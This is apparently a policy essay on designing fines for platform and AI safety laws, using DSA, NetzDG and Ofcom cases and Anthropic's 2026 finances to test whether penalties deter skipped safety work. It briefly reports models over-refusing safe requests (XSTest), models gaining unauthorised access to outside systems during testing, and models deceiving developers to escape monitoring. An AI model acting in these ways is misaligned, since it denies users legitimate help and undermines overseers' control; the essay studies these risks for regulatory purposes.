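| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | The largest services have extra duties | The regulator considers a provider's record, but the Act gives no figure |

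Germany's NetzDG required social networks to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. A single wrong decision did not normally lead to a fine. The government's 2018 fining guidelines set a starting amount for each combination of a network's size and the seriousness of the failure, which officials adjusted for the facts of the case. Together with the €50 million cap, the guidelines came closer to a complete penalty schedule than anything in the AI laws.

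The best-known fines under Germany's NetzDG were small and mostly punished procedural failures rather than failures to delete posts. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because its published report left out many of the complaints it had received. In 2022 the office fined the messaging service Telegram about €5.1 million for lacking a proper complaints channel and a contact for the German authorities. Officials could establish these failures without deciding whether any particular post was illegal.

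### The €120 million fine on X

The first fine under the Digital Services Act came two years after the investigation began. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed three fines on the social network X:

- €45 million for selling the blue tick, which had once marked accounts with a confirmed identity, to anyone who paid;
- €35 million for a database of advertisements that was hard to search;
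- €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

In its decision, the Commission gave reasons for these amounts but no calculation. It rated the blue tick as a particularly serious infringement because it deceived users directly, and the other two as at least serious. It treated the infringements' 27 months as a medium duration. It did not count recurrence as a factor, since X had no earlier decision against it, and it counted the law's newness in X's favour. It also considered X's possible gains, such as subscription fees for the blue tick, but did not estimate them.

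The Commission found that X's reach made all three infringements more serious. X had about 109 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission sent its preliminary findings, more than twice the threshold for the strictest tier. X objected that this reasoning would apply to any provider in the tier. The Commission replied that reach indicates both how careful a provider should be and how much harm a breach does, and that X was large even among the largest platforms. X's later reports gave 105 million and then 95 million users. The Commission could cite all three counts because reach was only one of several factors it considered, whereas a per-user fine would have required it to choose one.

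The ECR Group, a conservative group in the European Parliament, complained in *Commission's 120m X fine reveals the DSA's discretionary drift* that the Commission had cited "proportionality" instead of a measurable formula. The Commission holds that, without fining guidelines, the courts require it only to state clearly which factors it considered. Stating the factors may be enough to defend the decision in court, but other platforms could not use the decision to predict their own fines.

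Other parts of the decision are stricter than Irish GDPR practice. Each infringement has its own 6 percent cap, so three infringements could in theory cost 18 percent of turnover. X had three months to pay before interest began, and a company that appeals must pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. The Commission made Elon Musk personally liable for the fines together with three of his companies, whereas no executive had to pay anything under Facebook's settlement with the FTC. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, argues that large platforms probably worry more about having to reveal how they work than about fines of this size.

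The Commission can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover if a company does not correct the problem. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. At that rate, a developer that saved €50 million by skipping safety work would lose that amount in 37 days.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted the remedies X proposed after being fined €120 million in late 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Musk is still trying to overturn the fine in court, and the US government has said it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

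### Temu, AliExpress and what counts as a repeat

The next two fines went to online marketplaces. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for underestimating the risk of illegal products on its site. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. A testing firm bought products from Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests.

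In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess or reduce such risks. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission again allowed for the early stage of enforcement, so later fines could be higher. AliExpress had 193 million European users, so its fine was about €2.85 per user, compared with €1.10 for X. Reach clearly affects the fines, but they are not proportional to it.

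On 17 November the Commission issued a new preliminary finding that Temu had failed to reduce the risk of illegal products. If it fines Temu a second time, it will have to decide whether the failure counts as a recurrence, a term the Act does not define. The failure concerns a different duty and may have begun before the May decision. AliExpress received one fine for two similar failures, so the question of recurrence did not arise. If the Commission increased Temu's second fine for recurrence, Temu would therefore pay more partly because the Commission split its case in two.

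A platform can also avoid a fine by offering binding commitments. On the day the Commission fined X, it closed a case over TikTok's advertising database in return for promised changes (Chan, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, 2025). In November 2026 it accepted Meta's promise to make its complaints systems easier to use (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Commitments give quick results, but their effect depends on their wording. AliExpress made commitments in June 2025, and Jahangir reports that the Commission later found they lacked measurable targets and outside verification.

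### Grok

The Commission's investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into X, could lead to the first fine under the Act for an AI model's output. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could use Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 such images of children. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026. In October, the UK communications regulator published an update on its own Grok investigation (Ofcom, 2026).

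Vergnolle's criticism is about process. Large platforms have to assess the risks of their services every year, and X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports. In one of them, it rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

The case shows an advantage of fining a platform for a failing system instead of for each item. At the $2,500 per violation that California is seeking from OpenAI, fines for 23,000 images would total $57.5 million, but the regulator would have to find and prove each one. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission could fine X for leaving Grok out of its assessments, even for a year in which nobody had found an image. Vergnolle wants the decision to make clear that platforms cannot choose which of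 their integrated services to assess.

### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Ofcom first enforced the Online Safety Act against small services. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and in December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures* (McGrady, 2026) reports that Ofcom fined another pornography company £80,000 in June 2026.

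By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee (Griffiths, 2026). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount. Ofcom had concentrated on small services with specific risks, most of them overseas, and some had deliberately structured themselves to avoid enforcement.

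*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that, of the nine providers that had not paid their fines, four had blocked British visitors and three were operating unchanged. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service from British customers only while the service is breaking the rules, not for an unpaid fine. A provider that blocks the UK can therefore avoid paying its fine. Griffiths wants Parliament to close this gap.

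A fine can change a platform's behavior even if it is small or goes unpaid. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026). The fine included £700,000 for the missing checks and only £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. A provider gains little by ignoring such a request, because anyone can visit its site and see whether it checks ages. An AI developer would gain much more by withholding its internal test results.

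Griffiths expects larger companies to pay their fines more often than smaller ones, because they tend to have assets in the UK. The largest American AI developers have London offices and would probably pay too. A foreign developer that only publishes its model's weights might have nothing in the UK to seize. Blocking British visitors from its website would not stop British users from running copies they already had.

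### Whether fines make platforms delete too much

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee (2025) claim that the Digital Services Act forces platforms to censor Americans. The fine on X is poor evidence for this, because none of the three infringements involved leaving a post online. A better test is Germany's NetzDG, which set deadlines for deleting posts but no equally strong penalty for deleting lawful ones.

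*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the research group The Future of Free Speech, examines comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. The group's lawyers found that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent were lawful, with the highest share in Germany. In Sweden, which had no law like NetzDG, the share was still about 95 percent. The study could not separate deletions prompted by a fear of fines from other deletions, such as platforms removing spam and insults under their own rules, page owners removing comments they disliked, and people removing their own.

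By their own figures, YouTube removed about 27 percent of the items reported under NetzDG in the first half of 2018 and Twitter about 11 percent, which suggests that they did not delete everything people complained about. Platforms may still have deleted too much, because they can respond to the law by tightening their own rules, and those deletions do not appear in the NetzDG figures. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that after the law took effect, anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in places with many far-right Facebook users, a benefit to weigh against any loss of lawful speech.

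Evidence of over-removal is clearer where a company is liable for individual items. Dara (2012), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven online companies, and six removed more than the law required. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the incentive a fine per post creates to remove doubtful posts rather than risk a penalty.

An AI developer faces a similar choice when its model receives a request that is probably harmless. If the law penalises each harmful answer and refusing loses the developer only a little goodwill, the developer has an incentive to train the model to refuse whenever in doubt. Some models refused too readily even without fines. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues gave several models 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, now out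 of date, refused 38 percent outright.

Penalties per user or per answer, which Florida's suit against OpenAI might produce, would give developers more reason to make their models refuse requests. The California and New York safety laws have less of this effect, because a developer that follows its framework owes nothing for a single bad answer. A legislature that penalised harmful answers could also require developers to measure and report how often their models refuse harmless requests. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post and to let users appeal.

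### Strikes against users

Platforms penalize their own users more heavily for repeat violations. YouTube usually warns a channel for its first violation. After that, it blocks uploads for one week on the first strike and two weeks on the second, and it removes the channel after a third strike within 90 days. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material.

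YouTube reported in 2019 that 94 percent of users with a first strike never received a second. Meta reported in 2023 that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days. Neither company compared these users with similar rule-breakers who received no strike. Many would have stopped anyway, because they had broken the rules by mistake or rarely posted.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores each comment and deletes those above a threshold, so the study compared users whose comments scored just above it with users whose comments scored just below. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the affected users. It also reduced how much they commented, but for a shorter time. Hiding comments had little effect. The study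 supports prompt and visible sanctions, but it did not test whether a second sanction should be heavier than the first.

Strikes also fail when users can start again under a new name. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Commission's objection that Temu penalises individual stores rather than the traders behind them, who may run several. Legislators face the same problem with an AI laboratory whose owner can sell it or move its staff to a new company.

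### Whether the AI laws should count users too

The Digital Services Act's strictest duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. The Commission could then fine OpenAI up to 6 percent of turnover, twice the AI Act's cap, for a poor risk assessment, and it would treat wide use as a reason for a larger fine. California and New York also penalise failures of process, but their maximum penalties do not depend on reach.

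The Commission fined Temu for doing its assessment badly and used its own product tests as proof, whereas California lets AI developers choose their own tests. A regulator with the Commission's powers could order its own tests of a model and compare the results with the developer's assessment. Larger fines would then encourage developers to improve their process, not merely to write vaguer frameworks.

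Whether the fine should also rise with reach depends on what the process is meant to prevent. The Commission's argument that more users means more harm works for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because each additional user may be a victim. If a developer skips the test for that fault, the penalty should be higher for a product with 100 million users than for one with 100,000. The argument is weaker for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since a few dangerous users could be enough. The Commission's other argument, that a provider with more users should take more care, fails for a model with no outside users, like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

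A penalty schedule could therefore apply a reach factor only to failures in processes that protect individual users, and base the penalty for other failures on what the model can do. Regulators would have to decide which kind of risk each skipped test addressed. That should usually be possible, because developers' frameworks already organise tests by risk, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. A skipped test for a general fault, such as a tendency to deceive, would be harder to classify, because it could both mislead millions of users and help a model escape its developer's control.

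## Whether these schedules make safety pay for a frontier developer

A regulator can classify every skipped test correctly and still fail to deter a developer if the largest fine is small compared with what the developer gains by skipping a test. The examples so far have used an invented saving of $50 million. Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026, before listing its shares, so the expected-penalty formula can now use a real developer's revenue.

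### The maximum fines against Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about $184 million a day. Its operating expenses in the same quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

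The EU caps fines at 3 percent of turnover in the previous financial year, and Anthropic is growing so fast that the choice of year greatly changes the maximum. Its turnover was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, and if the last quarter matched the third, the total for the year would be about $50 billion. If the AI Act follows the GDPR in using the year before the decision, the maximum fine is about $138 million for a decision in 2026 and $1.5 billion for one in 2027.

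A developer's gain depends on which rule it breaks. Skipping one test might save the $50 million used in the earlier examples, but neglecting safety work altogether would save more. If we assume that safety work takes up 1 percent of operating expenses, Anthropic would save about $700 million a year at its third-quarter rate of spending.

A developer that skips a month of testing can also release a model a month earlier. Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.85 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.65 billion in the third, an increase of about $600 million each month. If a delay held back all this growth for one month, Anthropic would lose about $600 million in sales. If half of that would have been spent on computing power, the lost profit would be about $300 million. The true loss would be lower if much of the growth came from older models, and higher if customers who left during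 the delay did not return.

The last three columns of the table show how likely detection must be for the maximum fine to outweigh each gain.

| Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | One test ($50 million) | One month ($300 million) | A year's safety work ($700 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 8 minutes | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | 23 minutes | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
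| AI Act, decision in 2026: $138 million | 18 hours | 36% | Impossible | Impossible |
| AI Act, decision in 2027: $1.5 billion | 8 days | 3% | 20% | 47% |

"Impossible" means that breaking the rule is profitable even if regulators catch every violation. Even then, a court would have to find more than 300 violations for penalties at California's rate to exceed a $300 million gain. New York's higher maximum for repeat offenders makes no practical difference to a company of this size.

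Only the EU's cap for 2027 is large enough to deter all three violations, and only if the Commission is fairly likely to catch them and imposes the maximum. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine for releasing a month early would have to exceed $3 billion, or 6 percent of turnover, twice the AI Act's cap. European regulators also usually impose fines far below their caps. TikTok's GDPR fine was about 0.4 percent of its group's turnover. The same percentage of a $50 billion turnover is $200 million. That would deter a developer from skipping the $50 million test if the chance of detection were above 25 percent, but it would not deter the early release even if detection were certain.

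Anthropic also earns revenue from customers it later has to remove. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of this year's sales came from customers who turned out to be breaking its usage rules. Five percent of nine months' revenue is about $1.7 billion. The estimate does not measure how dangerous these customers were, and Anthropic identified them itself. But it roughly indicates the sales a developer might lose by screening customers more strictly, and how large a fine for weak screening would have to be to outweigh those sales.

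### What else a violation could cost

A finding that a developer broke a safety law could cost it much more than the fine. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. If one of them left after such a finding, the loss would be more than a thousand times the maximum fine under SB 53. Customers could switch to other suppliers, but they may care more about a model's abilities than about a missed test, particularly if missing it got them a better model sooner.

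A penalty could cost shareholders more than the company loses when customers leave. Anthropic listed at a value of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Ford and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 1 percent on average after a GDPR fine, and a fall of that size would take $15 billion off Anthropic's value. But it would put less pressure on Anthropic's managers than on managers at most companies. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board, so unhappy shareholders cannot easily replace directors or managers. The founders would still lose money on their own shares.

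The formula also assumes that a company considers only money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore lawfully pay for safety work that loses money. The duty does not specify how much they must spend, so a penalty is most useful in years when they would rather not pay for that work.

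Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated commitment to safety, and the company warned investors that they could leave if they came to doubt that commitment. A developer that struggles to replace its researchers has good reason to avoid an embarrassing finding, even if the fine is only $1 million. A developer whose staff care less about safety would not have this reason.

### Harm larger than the company

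In 1986 Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if it might cause harm larger than its assets, it takes only the precautions it would take if the harm equalled its assets.

By ordinary standards, Anthropic is far from judgment-proof. At the end of June, it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). By the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could easily pay the maximum fine under any current AI law.

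Penalties can deter less when a catastrophe would cause more harm than the developer is worth. Suppose skipping a safeguard creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses a developer's model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $10 trillion, and the expected harm is $10 billion. Anthropic's owners could lose at most the company's $1.5 trillion value, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. They would refuse to pay $3 billion for a safeguard that is worth $10 billion to the public. The owners of a laboratory worth $1 billion would refuse to pay more than $1 million.

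Raising the fine with the number of victims does not help once the fine exceeds everything the company owns. Suppliers would also compete with the government for what was left. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. According to Dina, when the total was $518 billion, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of it or had to pay that share regardless of usage. There might also be no court left to collect a fine after the worst outcomes, which Anthropic's prospectus calls "existential risks to society".

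One alternative is to fine developers for skipping a safeguard instead of for causing a disaster, as California and New York do. If regulators were certain to detect the violation, a $10 billion fine would make the developer bear the whole expected harm, and Anthropic could pay it. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to be $100 billion, which would use up most of the cash and credit Anthropic had in September. Better detection would lower the fine needed and make it more likely that the company could pay. But no current AI law allows a fine anywhere near $10 billion for a company of Anthropic's size.

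Legislators could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of insurance. No insurer would cover a $10 trillion loss, but one that covered the first $10 billion would have a reason to inspect the developer, because many of the faults that could cause a catastrophe could also cause a smaller accident.

### Charging for near misses

A reply by the law professor Gabriel Weil also relies on smaller accidents. In 2024 he proposed that when an AI system causes harm that a company can pay for, and the same fault could have caused harm too large for it to pay for, courts should award punitive damages for the larger risk as well. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe through these smaller cases, before a catastrophe happens.

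The size of each instalment follows from the formula for expected harm. Write *U* for the part of the catastrophic harm that the company could not pay, *c* for the chance of the catastrophe and *n* for the chance of a near miss. The extra penalty for each near miss is

*U* × *c* / *n*.

Suppose each release with a certain fault has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic and a one-in-100 chance of causing a near miss. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay only that much, leaving $8.5 trillion unpaid. Near misses are 1,000 times as likely as the pandemic, so the extra penalty for each should be $8.5 billion. The expected penalty is then $85 million per release. The one-in-100,000 chance of losing the company adds an expected $15 million, for a total of $100 million, which equals the expected harm of the pandemic. The developer then has a reason to spend up to $100 million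 on fixing the fault, compared with $15 million without the extra penalty.

The size of the penalty depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, which nobody has the data to estimate. If near misses were only 100 times as common as pandemics, instead of 1,000 times, the penalty should be $85 billion. Engineers can estimate how often a minor leak at a chemical plant precedes an explosion because there have been many leaks and some explosions, but AI has had some incidents and no catastrophe. A catastrophe might also come without any near misses, for example if the first person to get useful help with a biological weapon succeeded in using it.

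US courts would resist punitive awards far larger than the harm. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the harm would rarely be constitutional. An $8.5 billion award for a near miss that caused $100 million of damage would be 85 times the harm. A penalty that a legislature had fixed in advance would be more likely to survive, since the Court upheld awards of more than a hundred times the loss in a 1919 railway case.

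A law would also have to define a near miss. Anthropic's June framework partly does this. It would require developers to report certain events even if nobody is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would also have to report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. But a loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. If nobody was hurt, these would be reportable only under another part of the definition, although they are the kind of event Weil's proposal would use.

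### Danger before release

A penalty that grows with the number of users would start from zero for a model the developer has never released, even though such a model can endanger people and the developer can gain from using it for research. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In another amendment eight days later, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

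Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model for 30 days without the controls its framework requires, and the model's research brings the next release forward by a month. The gain is $300 million, as before. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, the penalty would be $30 million even if detection were certain.

A daily penalty based on spending would come closer to making safety pay. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $190 million a day in the third quarter. A charge of 10 percent of that would total about $570 million over the 30 days, enough to deter the violation if the chance of detection exceeded 53 percent. Expenses are a better base than revenue because a developer that concentrates on internal research still has to pay for computing power, even if it earns little.

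Regulators would then need to know what happens inside the company. The framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering internal models if they are substantially riskier than the public ones. In the EU, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging of what inspectors do. These are strong powers for finding violations, but the AI Act does not cover models used only for research before release.

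### Rivals

A developer that delays a release to finish testing may lose its place in the market as well as a month's sales. Suppose two developers each have to run a test that costs $50 million and takes a month. If only one skips it, that developer leads for a month and gains $2 billion, while the other loses $2 billion. If both skip it, neither leads.

| | B runs the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
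| **A runs the test** | Each loses $50 million | A loses $2.05 billion, B gains $2 billion |
| **A skips the test** | A gains $2 billion, B loses $2.05 billion | Neither gains nor loses |

Developers A and B each gain $2.05 billion by skipping safety measures, whatever the other does. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, only a fine above $20.5 billion, or 41 percent of a $50 billion turnover, would deter them.

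The $2 billion is an invented figure, but competition clearly costs developers a lot. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests that rivals' price cuts may be the cause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself, and that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

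Rivalry means a fine must be much larger to work, but once it works, complying costs each developer less. If each developer expects the other to run the test, neither loses its place, and each pays only $50 million. A developer can therefore sensibly support a $20 billion penalty that it would never have to pay, which may be part of why Anthropic asks for penalties that rise with revenue.

This works only if the law covers every serious competitor and regulators catch violations by each of them about equally often. If B operates where regulators cannot reach it, a large enough fine still makes A run the test, but A then loses $2.05 billion and B takes the lead with an untested model. The public gains only if A's model was the more dangerous one or if users and governments keep B's model out. Legislators who fear this outcome will be tempted to set low fines for everyone, and the developers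 most worried about rivals will encourage them to.

### Whether escalation punishes honest companies

A developer that reports an incident may give prosecutors evidence that it broke its own framework. Polinsky and Shavell's survey recommends a lower fine for self-reporting, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the case for this in 1994. Higher penalties for repeat offenders weaken the incentive to report, because the report also gives the company a record that can raise its later fines.

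Suppose the fine is $500 million for a first violation and $1.5 billion for a later one, the same ratio as in New York, and regulators catch one in ten unreported violations. The developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being fined for another violation while its record lasts, so a record has an expected cost of 20 percent of the extra $1 billion, or $200 million. If it stays silent, it has a one-in-ten chance of paying $500 million and acquiring a record, for an expected cost of $70 million. If it reports, it is certain to acquire a record, which would cost it $200 million even if the regulator waived the whole fine, so it would stay silent.

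The law could repair this schedule in two ways. It could stop counting promptly reported violations towards the uplift. A fine of $69 million would then be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice, and it would still exceed the $50 million the developer saved. Alternatively, the law could add a separate penalty for concealment. For a developer with a one-in-ten chance of being detected, that penalty would have to exceed $1.3 billion, even if reporting carried no fine.

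Not counting reported violations seems better, but the exemption should lapse if a developer repeats a violation that it has already reported and not fixed. Otherwise, the developer could report the same fault after every release and treat $69 million as the price of skipping a test, when skipping it is sometimes worth $300 million. A developer that reports several different accidents should keep the exemption.

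Jennifer Arlen pointed out a related problem in 1994. A company that investigates its own employees deters some of their offences, but it also produces evidence against itself. Suppose a developer has ten safety violations a year, and a new internal team would reduce them to six. The team's records would also raise the chance that a regulator discovers each violation from 10 percent to 30 percent. The expected number of fines would rise from 1 to 1.8 a year, so at $500 million per fine, expected penalties would rise from $500 million to $900 million even though the developer committed fewer violations. To avoid this increase, the fine for a company with such a team would have to fall below about $278 million, and slightly further to cover the team's salaries.

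Failing to report an incident is itself a violation under the AI laws in force in California and New York. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report and forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about safety. But at $1 million per violation, a late report costs little more than an honest one. That difference would matter little to a company that thought the report might bring a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, in which the state disputes how many incidents OpenAI disclosed.

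US securities law gives developers a far stronger reason to be candid. A company that sells shares to the public is liable to buyers for material misstatements or omissions in its registration statement, even innocent ones, for losses of up to the offering price. For Anthropic's share sale, that is up to $81.3 billion, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million for a false safety statement in California. This difference may explain why the disclosures about models entering outside systems appeared in a document for investors. Investors are a poor substitute for a safety regulator, though, because an incident can endanger the public without mattering to the share price.

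### Employees and auditors

Employees who know about a violation can raise the chance of detection well above one in ten. If 20 employees know that their company skipped a test, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the government, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. A fine of $470 million would then outweigh the $300 million gain from an early release. Real employees do not decide independently, because they share a fear of losing their jobs and, in a company about to sell shares, of losing money.

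Anthropic's framework would give employees an anonymous reporting channel inside the company and ban both retaliation and contracts that stop them from reporting, but it does not propose paying them. US securities law gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, but only in cases worth more than $1 million, and the fine for a single violation of SB 53 cannot exceed that amount. A larger maximum fine would therefore also improve detection if the law gave a share to employees who report violations.

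Auditors are the other way to find violations that leave no outside victim. If they caught half of all skipped tests, a fine of $600 million, which is well within the EU's cap for 2027, would be enough to deter the early release. If lenient auditors raised the chance of detection only from 10 to 15 percent, the fine would still have to be $2 billion.

Anthropic has made two different proposals about auditors. The June framework recommends that evaluators see the unredacted risk report, question the developer and publish a review. It also suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, so that developers cannot pick the most generous. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators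 could certify themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

### Orders that stop a release

An order that keeps a model off the market takes away what the developer hoped to gain from breaking the rule, and it prevents the harm instead of only discouraging it. The regulator does not have to estimate the gain, and the order works even if the developer could not pay a fine. If a month's delay costs Anthropic $300 million, a one-month order costs it 300 times California's maximum fine of $1 million.

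Like a fine, an order to keep a model off the market is a weak deterrent if regulators seldom catch violations. Suppose a developer skips a month of testing, and a regulator that finds out blocks sales until the developer has done the tests. The developer still has a reason to skip them, because it loses the month it gained only if it is caught. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the order would have to last more than ten months to make skipping unprofitable. Requiring someone to check the tests before any model goes on sale avoids this problem, because every release is then examined.

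The EU's interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before any formal case begins, are a limited power of this kind. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission must show urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also have preliminary evidence of an infringement, so it cannot use this power against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. An order also covers only the EU, so the developer could still earn money from the model elsewhere.

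US proposals differ mainly in who has to go to court and how dangerous the model must be:

- The Senate negotiators' plan would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and a company that disagreed could challenge the decision in federal court, as Stan reports. How much power the government would have was still under discussion in September.
- Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act on an evaluator's warning of catastrophic risk, and also if the evaluator lacked independence or enough time and access.
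- Anthropic's October draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

The October draft is much narrower than the June framework, which did not require the danger to be imminent. The draft also limits the causes of that danger to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, and bars every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. It would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

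Safety advocates criticised the draft for days. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would make a model much harder to block and sets no standards for evaluators. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". According to Stanciuc, Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That change would not affect the test for blocking a model, which matters more for deterrence.

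The imminence requirement is the hardest part of the draft to defend. A model that can help design a biological weapon may be dangerous for years before anyone uses it that way, and once an attack is imminent, a court order against the developer may come too late. The requirement does protect companies from officials who dislike them, but so would the June framework's fixed list of violations or quick review by a judge.

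Which side has to sue also determines who bears the losses from delay. Suppose a court takes three months to rule. If the model stays off the market meanwhile, an innocent developer loses $900 million. If it stays on sale, the public bears the risk. With a one-in-ten chance that the model causes $10 billion of damage in those months, the expected harm is $1 billion, about the same as the developer's loss. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of the $10 trillion pandemic, the expected harm is $10 billion, and it is clearly better to block the model first. The framework's option of a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it would reduce the loss from wrongly blocking a model, to about $150 million if a judge ruled within two weeks.

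A blocking order still needs a penalty behind it, and a fixed amount can again be too small. The FRONTIER Act would charge up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. If the forbidden model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, about $18 million a day, the company would do better to pay the fine and keep selling. The Digital Services Act's maximum daily charge, 5 percent of turnover, would also be too small, at about $9 million. To deter defiance, a daily penalty has to take a larger share of the company's revenue than the forbidden model supplies. The FRONTIER Act's threat of criminal prosecution for wilful violations is probably the stronger deterrent here, since executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

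## Whether they favour established companies over newcomers

A fine large enough to deter a company of Anthropic's size could ruin a developer with a few million dollars in sales, and so could the cost of the safety tests it enforces. A company pays the fine only if a regulator finds, rightly or wrongly, that it broke the rules, but it pays for compliance whenever it obeys them. A law can therefore spare small companies from heavy fines and still require tests they cannot afford. Critics who argue that AI laws protect large companies often treat the two costs as one.

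### What three developers would pay

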